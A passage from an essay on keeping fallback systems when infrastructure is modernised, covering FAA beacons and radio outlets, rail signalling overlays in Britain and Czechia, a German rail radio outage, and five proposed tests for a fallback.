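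The remaining beacons are also wearing out. Most are more than 30 years old, and the FAA has no contract for buying replacements. Its options include taking parts from other units. The programme funded the removal of some beacons and extended the range of others, but it did not fund maintenance of those that remain. Anyone who keeps part of an old system as a backup needs a separate budget for its upkeep, because the usual argument for removal is that it saves money.

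The FAA has since made a similar correction to its plan for the radio outlets through which pilots reach its flight information service. It had planned to remove all the outlets outside Alaska. EAA's *FAA to Decommission Remote Communications Outlets* (2026) reports that, after public comments and further safety assessments, the agency decided to keep 262 and remove 674, starting in September 2026. In both cases, the equipment was still standing when users told the agency about needs that its first plan had missed.

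### Railways that run both systems first

British railways have taken the opposite approach, keeping the whole old system for a time and then removing it completely. On the Northern City Line in London, trains first ran with in-cab signalling while the lineside signals were still in place, an arrangement called an *overlay*.

Performance dipped at first, and drivers had particular trouble starting a journey in the new mode, according to Rail Engineer's *An update on the East Coast Digital Programme (ECDP)*. All the drivers had finished training by autumn 2024, and Network Rail waited until May 2025 to remove the signals. About half of the 138,000 services that Network Rail counts as having run with in-cab signalling did so while the signals were still there. People involved described the removal as underwhelming.

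The line was an easy place to start because it had only one operator and one type of train. The next stage, on the East Coast Main Line, involves 40 types of train, more than 3,000 drivers and over 700 signals. Freight locomotives are proving especially hard to equip. A 15-mile overlay between Welwyn and Hitchin came into use in August 2026, and Network Rail expects to finish the whole project in the 2030s, according to its *East Coast Digital Programme*.

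The overlay is for training and testing and will not remain as a backup. Much of the expected saving comes from maintaining fewer signals, and keeping both systems would lose that saving. After Welwyn to Hitchin, Network Rail plans to remove signals from later sections without first running an overlay. That is reasonable for drivers who already know the system, but an overlay also exposes faults in local equipment and data. Without one, testing will have to find those faults.

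From January 2025, the Czech Republic required trains on more than 600 km of main line to use in-cab signalling (ETCS). The Czech Ministry of Transport's *The first month when trains were operated under exclusive ETCS supervision* reports that 99.1 percent of trains completed their journeys under full supervision without a failure. Railway News' *Czech ETCS Confirms Zero Stop-Signal Incidents in 2025* adds that state auditors found no case of a train running past a stop signal on these lines that year. This is a gain in safety, because the old system depended on drivers to notice and obey each signal.

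One Saturday early in 2025, the radio link that carries the in-cab signals failed. Trains stopped, then gradually resumed on the old signalling at no more than 100 km/h, according to RailMarket's *UPDATE Czechia*. There were long delays, but the radio was working again later that morning.

In June 2026 a fault in the same kind of radio system stopped every train in Germany for about two hours. It began during the scheduled replacement of a component, according to The Record's *German rail services resume after wireless communications outage*. Drivers and dispatchers talk to each other over this radio, which is also used for signalling. A railway that plans to fall back on spoken instructions therefore has to check that it can still give them when the radio link fails.

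### Tests for a fallback

These cases, together with the earlier failures on roads, grids and markets, suggest five tests. Each places a burden on operators, who have reasonable objections to it.

*Is it independent of the main system?* The operator has to look for common-cause failures and make sure that an idle backup cannot interfere, as the NYSE's did. Independence can be cheap if it covers only the essential function, even where a complete second system would cost too much. RAIB reports that after the Cambrian incident, staff began using the control centre's existing data logger to check that speed limits had loaded. The NYSE's main system now keeps its own record of which auctions have taken place. The FAA tells pilots practising a beacon approach not to load it into their GPS, which costs nothing.

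*Can outsiders use it?* An operator that knows every user can equip them all instead of maintaining signals for the few who lack the new equipment. A railway, for example, can refuse entry to a locomotive without in-cab signalling. Because a city cannot require such equipment of a child on a bicycle, its streets need signs or signals that anyone can see. These can be inexpensive, as Philadelphia's stop signs are.

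*Is it large enough?* The cost objection is strongest here. British air traffic control had good reasons not to keep enough staff to process every flight plan by hand. A fallback that only has to bring everyone to safety can be much smaller, so the FAA needs one suitable airport within 100 nautical miles, not a backup at every airport. But the fallback still has to be large enough for everyone who will need it at once. If 40 aircraft head for an airport that can land 20 an hour without GPS, the last will wait nearly two hours, perhaps longer than its fuel lasts. The operator should repeat this calculation as traffic grows.

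*Do people practise using the backup?* Drills take staff away from other work, and using a backup can cause a failure, as at the NYSE, where the trouble began with routine maintenance. Drills therefore need a clear end. The NYSE now checks separately at start-up that the backup is off, and a second person must approve any override of a failed check. Both measures cost little compared with a $9 million penalty. Operators can also save money by focusing drills on what people forget soonest.

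Cones, flares and an officer's raised hand are a fallback only if automated vehicles respond to them. A city could test this by closing a lane for a morning and sending an operator's cars through. Otherwise, it would discover faults in service, when road workers are already standing behind the cones. Developers may object that they cannot test every gesture and road layout, but the city could start with the signals its own crews use. It would have to repeat the test after major software updates, because a fix for one fault could make another worse. The operator should pay for the tests, since it gains from using the road.
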